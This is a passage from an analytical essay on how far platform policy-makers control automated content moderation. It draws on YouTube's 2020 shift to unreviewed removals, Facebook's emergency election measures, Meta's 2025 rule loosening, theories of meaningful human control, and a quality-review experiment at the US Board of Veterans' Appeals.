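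The public database doesn't contain the posts, but the DSA lets authorities request them from platforms. A harder problem is that the regulator's labellers would apply an official view of which speech deserved removal, which is the kind of power Klonick feared giving a government agency. They could reduce this danger by judging each post against the platform's published rules, as Appeals Centre Europe does, but they would then learn little about whether the rules themselves were good.

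## What happened when platforms changed their rules or settings

An audit describes a moderation system at one moment. Changes to the system's rules or settings provide another test of whether the people in charge direct it, because if they do, its decisions as a whole should shift in the way they intended. Platforms have made several large changes of this kind, but none was a controlled experiment, because users' behaviour and world events were changing at the same time.

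### YouTube's year without reviewers

YouTube's software normally flags videos for human reviewers, who decide what to do with them and clear millions every quarter. When the pandemic sent most reviewers home in early 2020, YouTube let the software remove videos without review, knowing that some would be harmless. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the alternative was to enforce only as much as the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, the company deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

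The table compares the quarter before the change with the first full quarter after it. The removal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, the appeal figures from MyJoyOnline, and the success rates from YouTube. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
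| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube's removals doubled overall from the first to the second quarter of 2020 and more than tripled in the two sensitive areas. But removals may have been unusually low in the first quarter. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives 8,988,500 removals for the second quarter of 2019, and the increase from that figure is only 27%.

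The appeals allow a rough estimate of how accuracy changed. If wrongly affected users were ten times as likely to appeal as others in both quarters, and reviewers judged the appeals correctly, the share of removals that were wrong rose from about 3% to about 9%. That would mean roughly 180,000 wrongful removals in the first quarter and a million in the second, of which YouTube reversed about one in six. The factor of ten is a guess, and the totals change a lot with it. But the odds that a removal was wrong tripled whatever the factor was, provided it was the same in both quarters.

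To limit the damage, YouTube put more staff on appeals and stopped issuing strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke a rule. The change to strikes may be why users still appealed only about 3% of removals even though their chances of winning had doubled, since creators without a strike had less reason to appeal.

The removals therefore changed as YouTube intended, and the company had predicted the drawback. It is less clear whether the change protected viewers, which was its purpose, because YouTube's account includes no figure for how often they saw harmful videos before or after it.

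### Facebook's emergency settings

Facebook prepared temporary measures, which staff called "break the glass", for the US election of November 2020. *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021) gives the company's account. Facebook feared that a surge of activity would overwhelm its normal enforcement, so its software limited the spread of live videos about the election and removed posts at lower confidence than usual, before anyone had reviewed them.

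The public knows little about most of the measures. *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) counts 63. A leaked congressional staff memo that Jackson co-wrote, *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), describes twelve of them.

One of the twelve was proportional demotion, which reduced a post's distribution by a percentage equal to the software's confidence that it was hate speech or incitement. The cook's post, with a score of 0.83, would have lost 83% of its audience. Internal messages suggested that the method worked very well, but Facebook could catch most violations only by also demoting posts with low scores. If 1,000 posts score 0.3 and the scores are accurate, 300 of them break the rule and 700 don't, but all of them lose 30% of their audience. According to Jackson, executives hesitated to accept this but gradually gave way.

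Facebook ended this measure in early December 2020 and brought it back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. It did much the same with its demotion of posts containing keywords about voter fraud.

That sequence allows a rough test. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, studied about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. The table gives the average number of reshares for posts reshared at least 100 times. "Misinformation" means posts that outside fact-checkers rated false.

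| Period | Emergency measures | Misinformation | Political posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9 October | Few | 770 | 735 | 951 |
| 9 October to 10 December | Many | 495 | 674 | 928 |
| 10 December to 1 January | Few | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| From 1 January | Many | 534 | 645 | 798 |

When the measures began, the average for misinformation fell by 36%, compared with 8% for political posts. The misinformation average rose when Facebook relaxed the measures, even though the average for political posts was falling. In January it fell again while the average for political posts recovered. Misinformation moved in the intended direction relative to political posts all three times, which is hard to attribute to changes in public interest in politics.

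This evidence still isn't proof, because the number of widely shared false posts had been falling since July, well before the emergency measures. González-Bailón and colleagues suspect that Facebook also made other changes it never documented. The dates are approximate, and the last period includes several days before the attack. The paper's academic authors asked Meta, where some of their co-authors work, for more details about the measures but did not get them.

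The study also found a gap in Facebook's ordinary rules. Facebook targeted the accounts with the biggest audiences by reducing the visibility of Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted false material. But users posting on their own profiles started 89% of the widely shared false posts, which spread from friend to friend.

### Too late to matter

The main dispute was over the timing of the measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported from leaked documents that Facebook had rolled back as many as 22 of them at some point after the election. Fortune (2021) reported from the same leak that the company did not use its strongest measures until the violence had begun. Rosen replied that Facebook had kept many of them in place through the inauguration, and called it absurd to blame the attack on how the company had handled one item in a long list. Facebook could have rolled back 22 of the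 63 measures and still kept many in place. The reshare figures suggest that false posts spread further while the measures were relaxed, but they can't show that this led anyone to the Capitol.

Facebook also changed its rules after the attack, announcing on 11 January that it would remove content containing "Stop the Steal", the slogan of the campaign against the election result. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) used daily records of posts from 2,551 American news pages and influencers. Starting on 12 January, 1,416 older posts disappeared. But these posts had already received nearly all the attention they were going to get, and removing them prevented less than 1% of their predicted reactions, comments and shares.

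Even in ordinary weeks, removal came late. Posts received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours, and half of the posts that disappeared had lasted at least 21 hours, so removal prevented only about 21% of predicted engagement. That estimate may be too low, because the records could miss posts that Facebook removed within a day, and those removals prevent the most engagement. Goldstein and colleagues couldn't distinguish posts that Facebook removed from posts that pages deleted themselves, and their report had not been peer-reviewed.

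The new rule changed which posts stayed on Facebook, but hardly anyone saw less of the material as a result. A count of removals would still have made the rule look successful.

There is no comparable figure for wrongful demotions and removals, a gap that Douek criticised in her interview with Hendrix. Facebook did measure the effect of some changes to Groups on its own growth. According to Jackson, it dropped them after an internal study found that they reduced harm but greatly slowed the growth of groups.

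### Meta's loosening in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta moved the other way, towards fewer removals, by rolling back its hate speech rules and fact-checking. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "recent elections" a catalyst (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*). Meta said it wanted to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It estimated that it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong, excluding its action against large spam attacks.

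Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company changed its settings as well as its rules. Its software kept looking for illegal content and the most serious violations, but for less severe violations Meta relied more on users to report a post before it acted. Meta switched off error-prone automated systems while staff worked on them. It also raised the thresholds for removal and, in some cases, required more than one layer of review.

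After Meta changed its policies, its moderation mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By August, weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Removals of hateful content also fell, to 3.4 million in the first quarter, the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

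A platform that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgment doesn't improve. Suppose it makes a million removals, of which 15% are wrong, then cuts back to 400,000, of which about 9% are wrong. Its mistakes fall by 75%, from 150,000 to 37,500. But the chance that any one removal is wrong falls by much less, and the platform makes 487,500 fewer correct removals. Meta's reports don't give the numbers needed to tell how closely this example matches what happened in the United States.

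The global figures suggest a more modest improvement in judgment, mostly on Instagram. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of June 2026, it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Comparing these figures with the December 2024 estimate of "one or two in ten" is risky, because that estimate left out the large spam attacks and the later figures may include them.

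Meta prefers to say that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That is true, but the measure has the same weakness as accuracy, because most of the posts it counts were never at risk of removal. The Post Millennial, a partisan news site, reports that Meta counted 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or over 570,000 a day in total.

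### More violent content, and five explanations

Meta reported little change in how often users saw most types of violating content. The main exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table shows its prevalence as a share of content views, with Meta's explanation for each change.

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
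| Q2 2025 | higher (no figure in the summary) | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The reported share tripled in eighteen months, but the labelling change in 2025 makes the earlier and later figures hard to compare. Some of the rise may come from labellers recognising violations they used to miss. The first part of the rise is easier to interpret. Between the end of 2024 and March 2025, views of violent content rose by two or three in every 10,000, and Meta said this was partly due to its effort to reduce mistakes. In August it attributed a further rise to those changes and said it had taken steps to limit the increase.

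The latest rise also occurred on Instagram, where the share went from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% in the first half of 2026. A real event, such as a war, could plausibly affect both apps at once. It could also have a larger effect under the new settings than under the old ones, and the published figures can't separate the effect of the event from that of the settings.

The prevalence of bullying and harassment changed less. On Facebook, it rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. It rose again in the third quarter, which Meta attributed largely to the labelling change. The summary for the first half of 2026 describes a stable picture with some exceptions, and bullying isn't listed among them.

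Prevalence counts only posts that break the current rules, so a rule change can alter it even if what users see stays the same. Suppose 100 of every million views are of insults that the old hate speech policy prohibited, and the new policy permits 40 of them. Prevalence would then fall by 40%. A survey that asked people what abuse they had encountered would avoid this problem. People remember badly and disagree about what counts as abuse, but the survey would still include the insults that Meta had stopped counting.

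Meta's own people also label the samples behind these figures. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that two people may judge the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. This guards against careless labelling but not against errors in the guidance the labellers follow.

Meta did what it said it would do, and as a side effect, views of violent content rose, as expected with a higher threshold for removal. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on how many wrongful removals it avoided for each additional view of violent content, and Meta's reports don't include enough data to calculate that.

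### The account bans of 2025

Meta intended the changes to reduce mistakes, but in the same year Instagram and Facebook users reported that it had wrongly banned their accounts. Meta's integrity reports for 2025 do not give the number or cause of these bans.

Two statements from Meta may bear on the account bans. In December, the company said it would keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure that it wasn't enforcing "based on policies that no longer exist". This suggests that some people may have stayed banned under rules Meta had since abolished, but it doesn't explain why anyone was wrongly banned. In March 2026, Meta disclosed that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 had more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period". It didn't connect the bug with the account bans or say which decisions the bug had affected.

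According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the count of false positives covers items of content that Meta wrongly removed, not accounts, so it wouldn't reveal a wave of bans.

A fault can be hard to see in quarterly totals even when they include its errors. If Meta normally makes 570,000 wrongful removals a day, a bug that doubled that number for three days would add 1.7 million but raise the quarterly total by only about 3%.

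Outsiders have had little chance to find the cause, because platforms rarely give Appeals Centre Europe the posts that led to suspensions. The Oversight Board has since agreed to examine, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts. Until the Board or someone else gets that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the bans came from a threshold, a faulty classifier, a bad entry in a matching bank or something else.

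### Who pays for the errors

YouTube and Meta could both greatly change the total number of removals within a few months, but they had much less control over whom the mistakes affected. YouTube chose the subjects in which it would accept more mistakes, and its software then picked the individual videos, including dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

Facebook struggled to tell which new groups were political, partly because an ordinary neighbourhood group could become political overnight, as many did during the protests after George Floyd's murder. As an emergency measure, it therefore stopped recommending any group less than 21 days old. The rule covers new political groups, but also non-political ones such as knitting clubs. As far as the public knows, Facebook has never lifted it.

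Meta's 2025 changes moved some of the burden of finding and reporting bullying onto the people already being harmed by it. If software no longer looks for bullying among adults, somebody has to report it, and often that will be the target, who has to read it first. Meta kept automatic protection for teenagers, so it can apply different settings to a group when it knows who belongs to it, but this is much harder when it can't identify the group from account details.

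The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's promise to make fewer moderation mistakes but worried about who would benefit. EFF (2025) cited a report that Meta's mistakes had included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content, and hoped the company would relax its restrictions for everyone and apply the change "not just to hot-button U.S. political topics".

The overall precision figure can't settle this, because most of the content it covers is spam. According to Meta, Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but on fewer than ten million posts for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and nine million posts for violence and incitement with 60% precision, its overall precision would be 91%. That is close to the figure it reported for June 2026, even though two in five of the removals for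 violence and incitement would be mistakes. For this reason, Meta calculates precision separately for different types of violation when it estimates the number of false positives.

Some users can also end up worse off even when total mistakes fall sharply. For example, a platform might wrongly remove 95,000 English posts and 5,000 Arabic posts before it changes its settings, and 15,000 and 10,000 afterward. It could truthfully announce that it had cut mistakes by 75%, even though Arabic speakers were losing twice as many harmless posts as before. Meta's reports on its 75% reduction in the United States don't break it down by language or group.

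## Who directed the decisions, and what carries over to other automated operations

YouTube and Meta could double or halve their removals within months, so their policy-makers clearly had some influence. But saying that they directed the decisions can mean that they caused, intended or controlled the overall pattern, and each claim needs different evidence.

### Caused, intended or controlled

Policy-makers caused a pattern if a different rule or setting would have produced a different one. YouTube's managers caused the rise in removals in spring 2020 by letting software act alone. They did this to protect viewers, and they foresaw but did not intend that more harmless videos would come down. Meta likewise knew that its ban on calling listed people "shaheed" removed a lot of ordinary speech, and kept the ban for years without wanting that result.

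Facebook's policy staff caused the removal of posts about Öcalan's prison conditions, because they wrote the default rule that covered such posts and then lost the exception that allowed them. They had intended the posts to stay up. They also didn't control the outcome, since the removals contradicted a decision they had already made and none of them noticed. "We never intended this" may be an honest defence, but it doesn't settle whether the company caused the harm or whether it should have been in control.

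People can also get what they intended by luck. If a platform wants users to see less violent content and a war ends, the amount they see will fall whether or not anyone at the platform controls it.

### The two conditions at each stage

The tracking and tracing conditions make the claim about control easier to test. Most published work on them is about weapons and vehicles, and no study seems to have applied both to moderation. The answers in the table are therefore judgments, based mainly on cases that Meta and its Oversight Board have made public.

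| Stage | Did outcomes respond to the policy-makers' reasons? | Did an identifiable person understand the stage and answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Partly. Rule changes shifted the totals, but Meta kept the "shaheed" ban for years after doubting it | Partly. The policy team knew the fault, but Meta doesn't name who makes the final decision |
| Guidance | Reviewers followed its words, including where the words missed the point | Not in the Öcalan case, where the responsible team didn't know an exception was missing |
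| Classifier | Yes for thresholds, often no for exceptions that depend on context | Rarely in public view. Engineers knew the scores, while policy staff answered for the rule |
| Language model | Possibly better, since staff can edit the policy directly, but independent evidence is scarce | Doubtful where another company built the model |
| Appeal | Often for the single post, seldom for similar posts | Unclear, because users may not know who or what reads their appeal |
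| Audit | Only for reasons that the labellers' standard includes | Someone answers for the figure, but not necessarily for fixing the cause |

The Oversight Board chooses cases that raise wider questions, so the table is better evidence of how each stage can fail than of how often it does.

Several of the failures happened where one team passed work to another. For example, engineers received the alert about the Colombian cartoon, but nobody removed the cartoon from the bank. On a platform with thousands of specialists, nobody may meet the tracing condition unless the company creates a job for it. *Strengthening Trust* (Kettemann, Mosene and colleagues, 2025) proposes a code of conduct under which platforms would clearly define how far they automate each kind of decision. The person in this job would then at least know which decisions software makes alone.

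A stage can do well on tracing and badly on tracking, or the reverse. Reddit's volunteer moderators can set AutoModerator, a bot, to delete every comment that contains certain words. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes this method as "entirely under the control of moderators". Tracing is easy because the moderator who wrote the list understands it completely. Tracking is poor because a bot that deletes comments containing "kill" will also delete "these stairs will kill me". A language model might correctly leave that comment up even though nobody at the platform could explain why it did.

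### How near a person's reasons lie to the outcome

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, place people's reasons on a scale by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. A driver's intention to steer right is very close to what the car does. Her plan to get home safely is further away, and the reasons behind a traffic law are further still. More distant reasons are usually more complex, and they affect the car only through nearer ones.

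On this account, delay alone doesn't weaken control. A vehicle on Mars can respond faithfully to someone on Earth who wants it to avoid a crater, even if the signal takes about 14 minutes to arrive. By the same logic, a rule that Facebook's staff wrote in 2017 could still have governed a removal in 2021.

In the cook's case, the contractor removed the post because it contained three elements. The person who wrote the guidance wanted reviewers to agree with one another, the head of policy wanted to prevent violence, and legislators wanted to protect both safety and free expression. The removal served the aims of the contractor and the guidance writer, but not those of the head of policy or the legislators.

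Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss a similar failure in a Tesla that hit a lorry in 2016 while on autopilot, killing the driver. The car would have braked if he had pressed the pedal, so it responded to his immediate intentions. It didn't respond to his more distant goal of arriving safely, because it failed to detect the lorry and had no way of slowing to a stop when he ignored its warnings. They conclude that more human intervention doesn't always mean more control, and that better automation can sometimes increase control. So Meta could replace contractors with language models without losing control, provided the models respond to the more distant reasons that the contractors had no time to consider.

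They also suggest a simple design rule, which is to act on the nearest reason unless it conflicts with a more distant one. On a platform, a reviewer who counted three elements but saw an obvious joke would pass the post to someone with the authority to depart from the guidance. If reviewers did this in 1% of a million daily decisions, and each case took five minutes, the platform would need about 100 specialists a day. The policy team would also get regular examples of where its guidance had failed.

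Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn against treating people as if they were in control when they hold only "very loose reins" and processes they don't really understand carry out their general plans. An executive who asks for fewer mistakes and gets them, without knowing which languages or groups benefited, fits that description fairly well.

### Reviewers who only confirm

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term quasi-automation for systems in which people rubber-stamp the software's decisions. He lists seven things to check: how much time the person has, how qualified they are, how much legal liability they carry, what support they get, whether they must adapt to the machine, whether they have all the relevant information, and whether they can overrule the machine and regularly do so.

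Wagner applies this idea to Facebook's outsourced reviewers, who had seconds for each item, earned little, and saw only the posts that an automated system sent them. He suggests that Facebook employed them partly to give the impression of human agency. The evidence for that motive is weak, since he cites no internal documents and no figure for how often reviewers overruled the software. His criteria are more persuasive. The cook's reviewer had too little time and didn't know that Marc was a friend. The reviewer had the power to leave posts up only when the guidance allowed it, and so rubber-stamped the guidance more than a machine's output.

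Wagner's larger worry is that the person with the least influence gets the blame. A border officer may have no real choice about searching a passenger picked out by an algorithm, but can still be personally liable for the search. Platforms can similarly shift blame to reviewers, as Facebook's public account of the Öcalan case did. They can also blame the software. A chapter of *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) calls this kind of evasion "agency laundering" and gives Facebook's automated advertising suggestions as an example. The chapter distinguishes it from a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed.

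Outsiders have trouble telling real review from rubber-stamping. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) used delay to infer human involvement, assuming that software had probably applied labels that appeared within seconds and that people were involved in those that took hours or days. By this measure, labels for threats and rudeness seemed to get more human oversight than some others. But delay doesn't show how carefully someone reviewed a post, which may wait two days in a queue and then get a three-second glance. Some automated labels were also slow because the system had to fetch a picture from another website.

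### When the company's reasons are commercial

The people who are supposed to direct moderation on a platform work for a business. When Facebook dropped changes to Groups because they slowed growth, the system followed the company's reasons quite closely. A platform might therefore satisfy the tracking condition by serving its advertisers at its users' expense.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that a company can be one of a system's controllers, and say that which reasons a system should track "remains a normative question". In one of their fictional cases, a driver wants to continue past a crash, but his car pulls over and makes him help because its designers ranked the legal duty to rescue above his plans. The DSA could have a similar effect if regulators made platforms put users' rights ahead of growth.

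*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* takes the firmer position that a system must track normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count in favour of an action, whether or not they motivate the people in charge. On this view, an advertiser's spending is no reason to leave up its threats. This answers the objection, but it makes tracking less useful as evidence of who directed the decisions, because a platform could respond to good reasons that none of its managers cared about. The paper itself points out that on many consequentialist theories everyone has the same moral reasons, so a system's response to one of them can't identify the person responsible.

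An auditor could use a rule's published purpose to set in advance which reasons should count, then submit the same borderline post from an ordinary account and from a large advertiser's account. If the platform repeatedly removes only the ordinary account's post, it is probably responding to something the rule doesn't mention. The cost of reviewers is a more legitimate commercial reason, since no platform has an unlimited budget, but users should be able to find out how much it affects the thresholds.

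### Moderation compared with other mass decisions

If a benefits agency or a bank directs automated decisions through policy, the record of content moderation suggests that its managers will control the totals fairly well but have much less control over rare exceptions and over which groups suffer the errors. Six differences between moderation and these operations affect how far that forecast applies.

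| Feature | Moderation | Benefits, credit and customer accounts | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Staff can restore a post, often after most people would have seen it | Back pay can't undo an eviction, and a late loan can't revive a lost house purchase | Against accepting similar error rates |
| Stakes for the person | Usually low for one post, high for an account | Often income, housing or access to money | Against accepting similar error rates |
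| Agreement on the right answer | People disagree about values as well as facts | Laws and contracts settle more cases | Towards better control than platforms have |
| Adversarial users | Spammers and abusers constantly adapt | Some fraud, but most applicants are not trying to evade the rules | Towards better control, except in fraud checks |
| Legal duties | Platforms write most of their own rules | Law often sets the rules as well as the procedure | Towards clearer responsibility, with less freedom to trade errors |
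| Chance of sampling errors | Checks are quick, but missed violations are rare | Errors may be more common, but checks take longer | Either way, depending on the cost of a check |

The differences in stakes and reversibility matter even when error rates are the same. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports that inaccurate decisions and long appeals have left American veterans without benefits. A 5% error rate in a platform's removals would not justify an agency wrongly refusing 5% of claims.

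The main reason to expect better results outside moderation is that people are more likely to agree on the right answer. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, gives the example of the "OK" hand emoji, which expresses approval in the United States and causes offence in Brazil. There is less disagreement of this kind about whether a benefit claimant's income is below a legal limit. Chiao and Harel add that norms about speech keep changing, partly because people break them and others have to decide whether the norm still makes sense. They think prevention suits narrowly defined, high-stakes acts under stable and widely accepted norms. Some benefit rules are stable in this way, but people can easily disagree about how to apply a test such as "unable to work".

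A lender eventually learns whether the people it accepted repaid, which makes credit seem easier still. But if it wrongly rejects a reliable borrower, it never sees the repayments that would have exposed the mistake. Similarly, a platform hears little about violations in private groups whose members approve of them.

Public bodies and lenders often face stronger legal demands for a human decision than platforms do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) identified 41 official documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. EU data protection law restricts decisions made by software alone if they seriously affect people. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if it largely determines whether someone gets a loan. A lender therefore can't escape the restriction just by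 having an employee confirm the score, which closes part of the loophole that concerned Wagner. But a legal duty to involve a person doesn't give that person the time or information to make the decision.

Rare errors take far more checks to measure than common ones, but the total time can still be lower if each check is quick. Suppose an agency with a 10% error rate needs two hours to re-examine each of the 865 files in its sample, and a platform with a 0.1% error rate needs 30 seconds for each of about 96,000 posts. The agency would spend about 1,730 hours and the platform about 800.

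Closing customer accounts is the closest match to content moderation. Like a platform, a bank or online shop that closes accounts for suspected fraud faces adversaries, keeps its detection methods secret and acts largely under its own terms. The nearest equivalent on a platform is account suspension, where outside review in Europe has worked worst. The forecast is therefore most relevant to these businesses.

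### The Veterans' Appeals experiment

Mashaw and Douek both expect management and quality control to correct faults that appeals miss. The best available test of this is *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), which covers nearly 600,000 cases from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals.

For almost 15 years, full-time staff attorneys checked a random 5% to 10% of the judges' drafts. If they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so the judge could correct the draft before issuing it. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of cases that came back after a further appeal.

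Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been equally good on average before the check. If the check worked, courts should later have sent back fewer of the reviewed cases. According to the summary by Agarwal and colleagues, courts did not send back appreciably fewer. The estimates were precise because they drew on tens of thousands of reviewed drafts, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

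The Board advertised an accuracy rate of 94%. The study concluded that this figure was inaccurate, according to Medical Xpress (2019). David Ames, a co-author who used to run the quality review office, called it "an essentially arbitrary number" and said it hid quality problems. He thought the attorneys could have spent their time reducing errors instead.

The 94% figure may also explain why the checks achieved so little. If attorneys find fault with only six drafts in 100, judges can correct at most six. If courts mostly object to things the attorneys don't count as errors, even those six corrections will hardly affect the appeals. Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, complain that the programme gave the Board "no incentive to improve".

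The experiment's random selection of drafts can't rule out the possibility that judges took more care with every draft because they knew any of them might be checked. This would have improved both groups equally, so a comparison between them would not have shown it. The authors' criticism of the programme makes a large effect of this kind seem unlikely.

The result is a serious warning for the systems view about one popular remedy, quality assurance. In the companion article *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues call quality assurance the leading academic response to the limits of individual hearings, and present their study as its first rigorous test. They also examined three federal agencies and found deep ambiguity about its purpose. An agency that wants a reassuring number will probably run different checks from one that wants to find its mistakes.

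But Mashaw proposed looking for the common causes of errors, and correcting drafts one at a time does not do that. When GAO, the US government's audit office, later reviewed the Board, it found that staff were still sampling drafts every month for types of error that the Board had defined, and had not fully assessed the underlying causes of common errors. The study is therefore evidence against the assumption that sampling and correcting decisions will improve a system, but it leaves Mashaw's stronger proposal largely untested.

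A platform could test that proposal fairly cheaply by finding a common cause of error, such as the treatment of jokes in the threats guidance, and giving corrected guidance to a randomly chosen half of its review teams. People outside those teams would then judge a sample of decisions from both halves against the published rule, without knowing which guidance each team had used. Assigning guidance to whole teams rather than individual reviewers would make the new guidance less likely to influence the comparison group.

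Outsiders would still depend on the platform to share the results. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, the veterans' study used data that no outside researcher had seen, along with internal records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. That law applies to federal agencies, not to private companies such as Meta.
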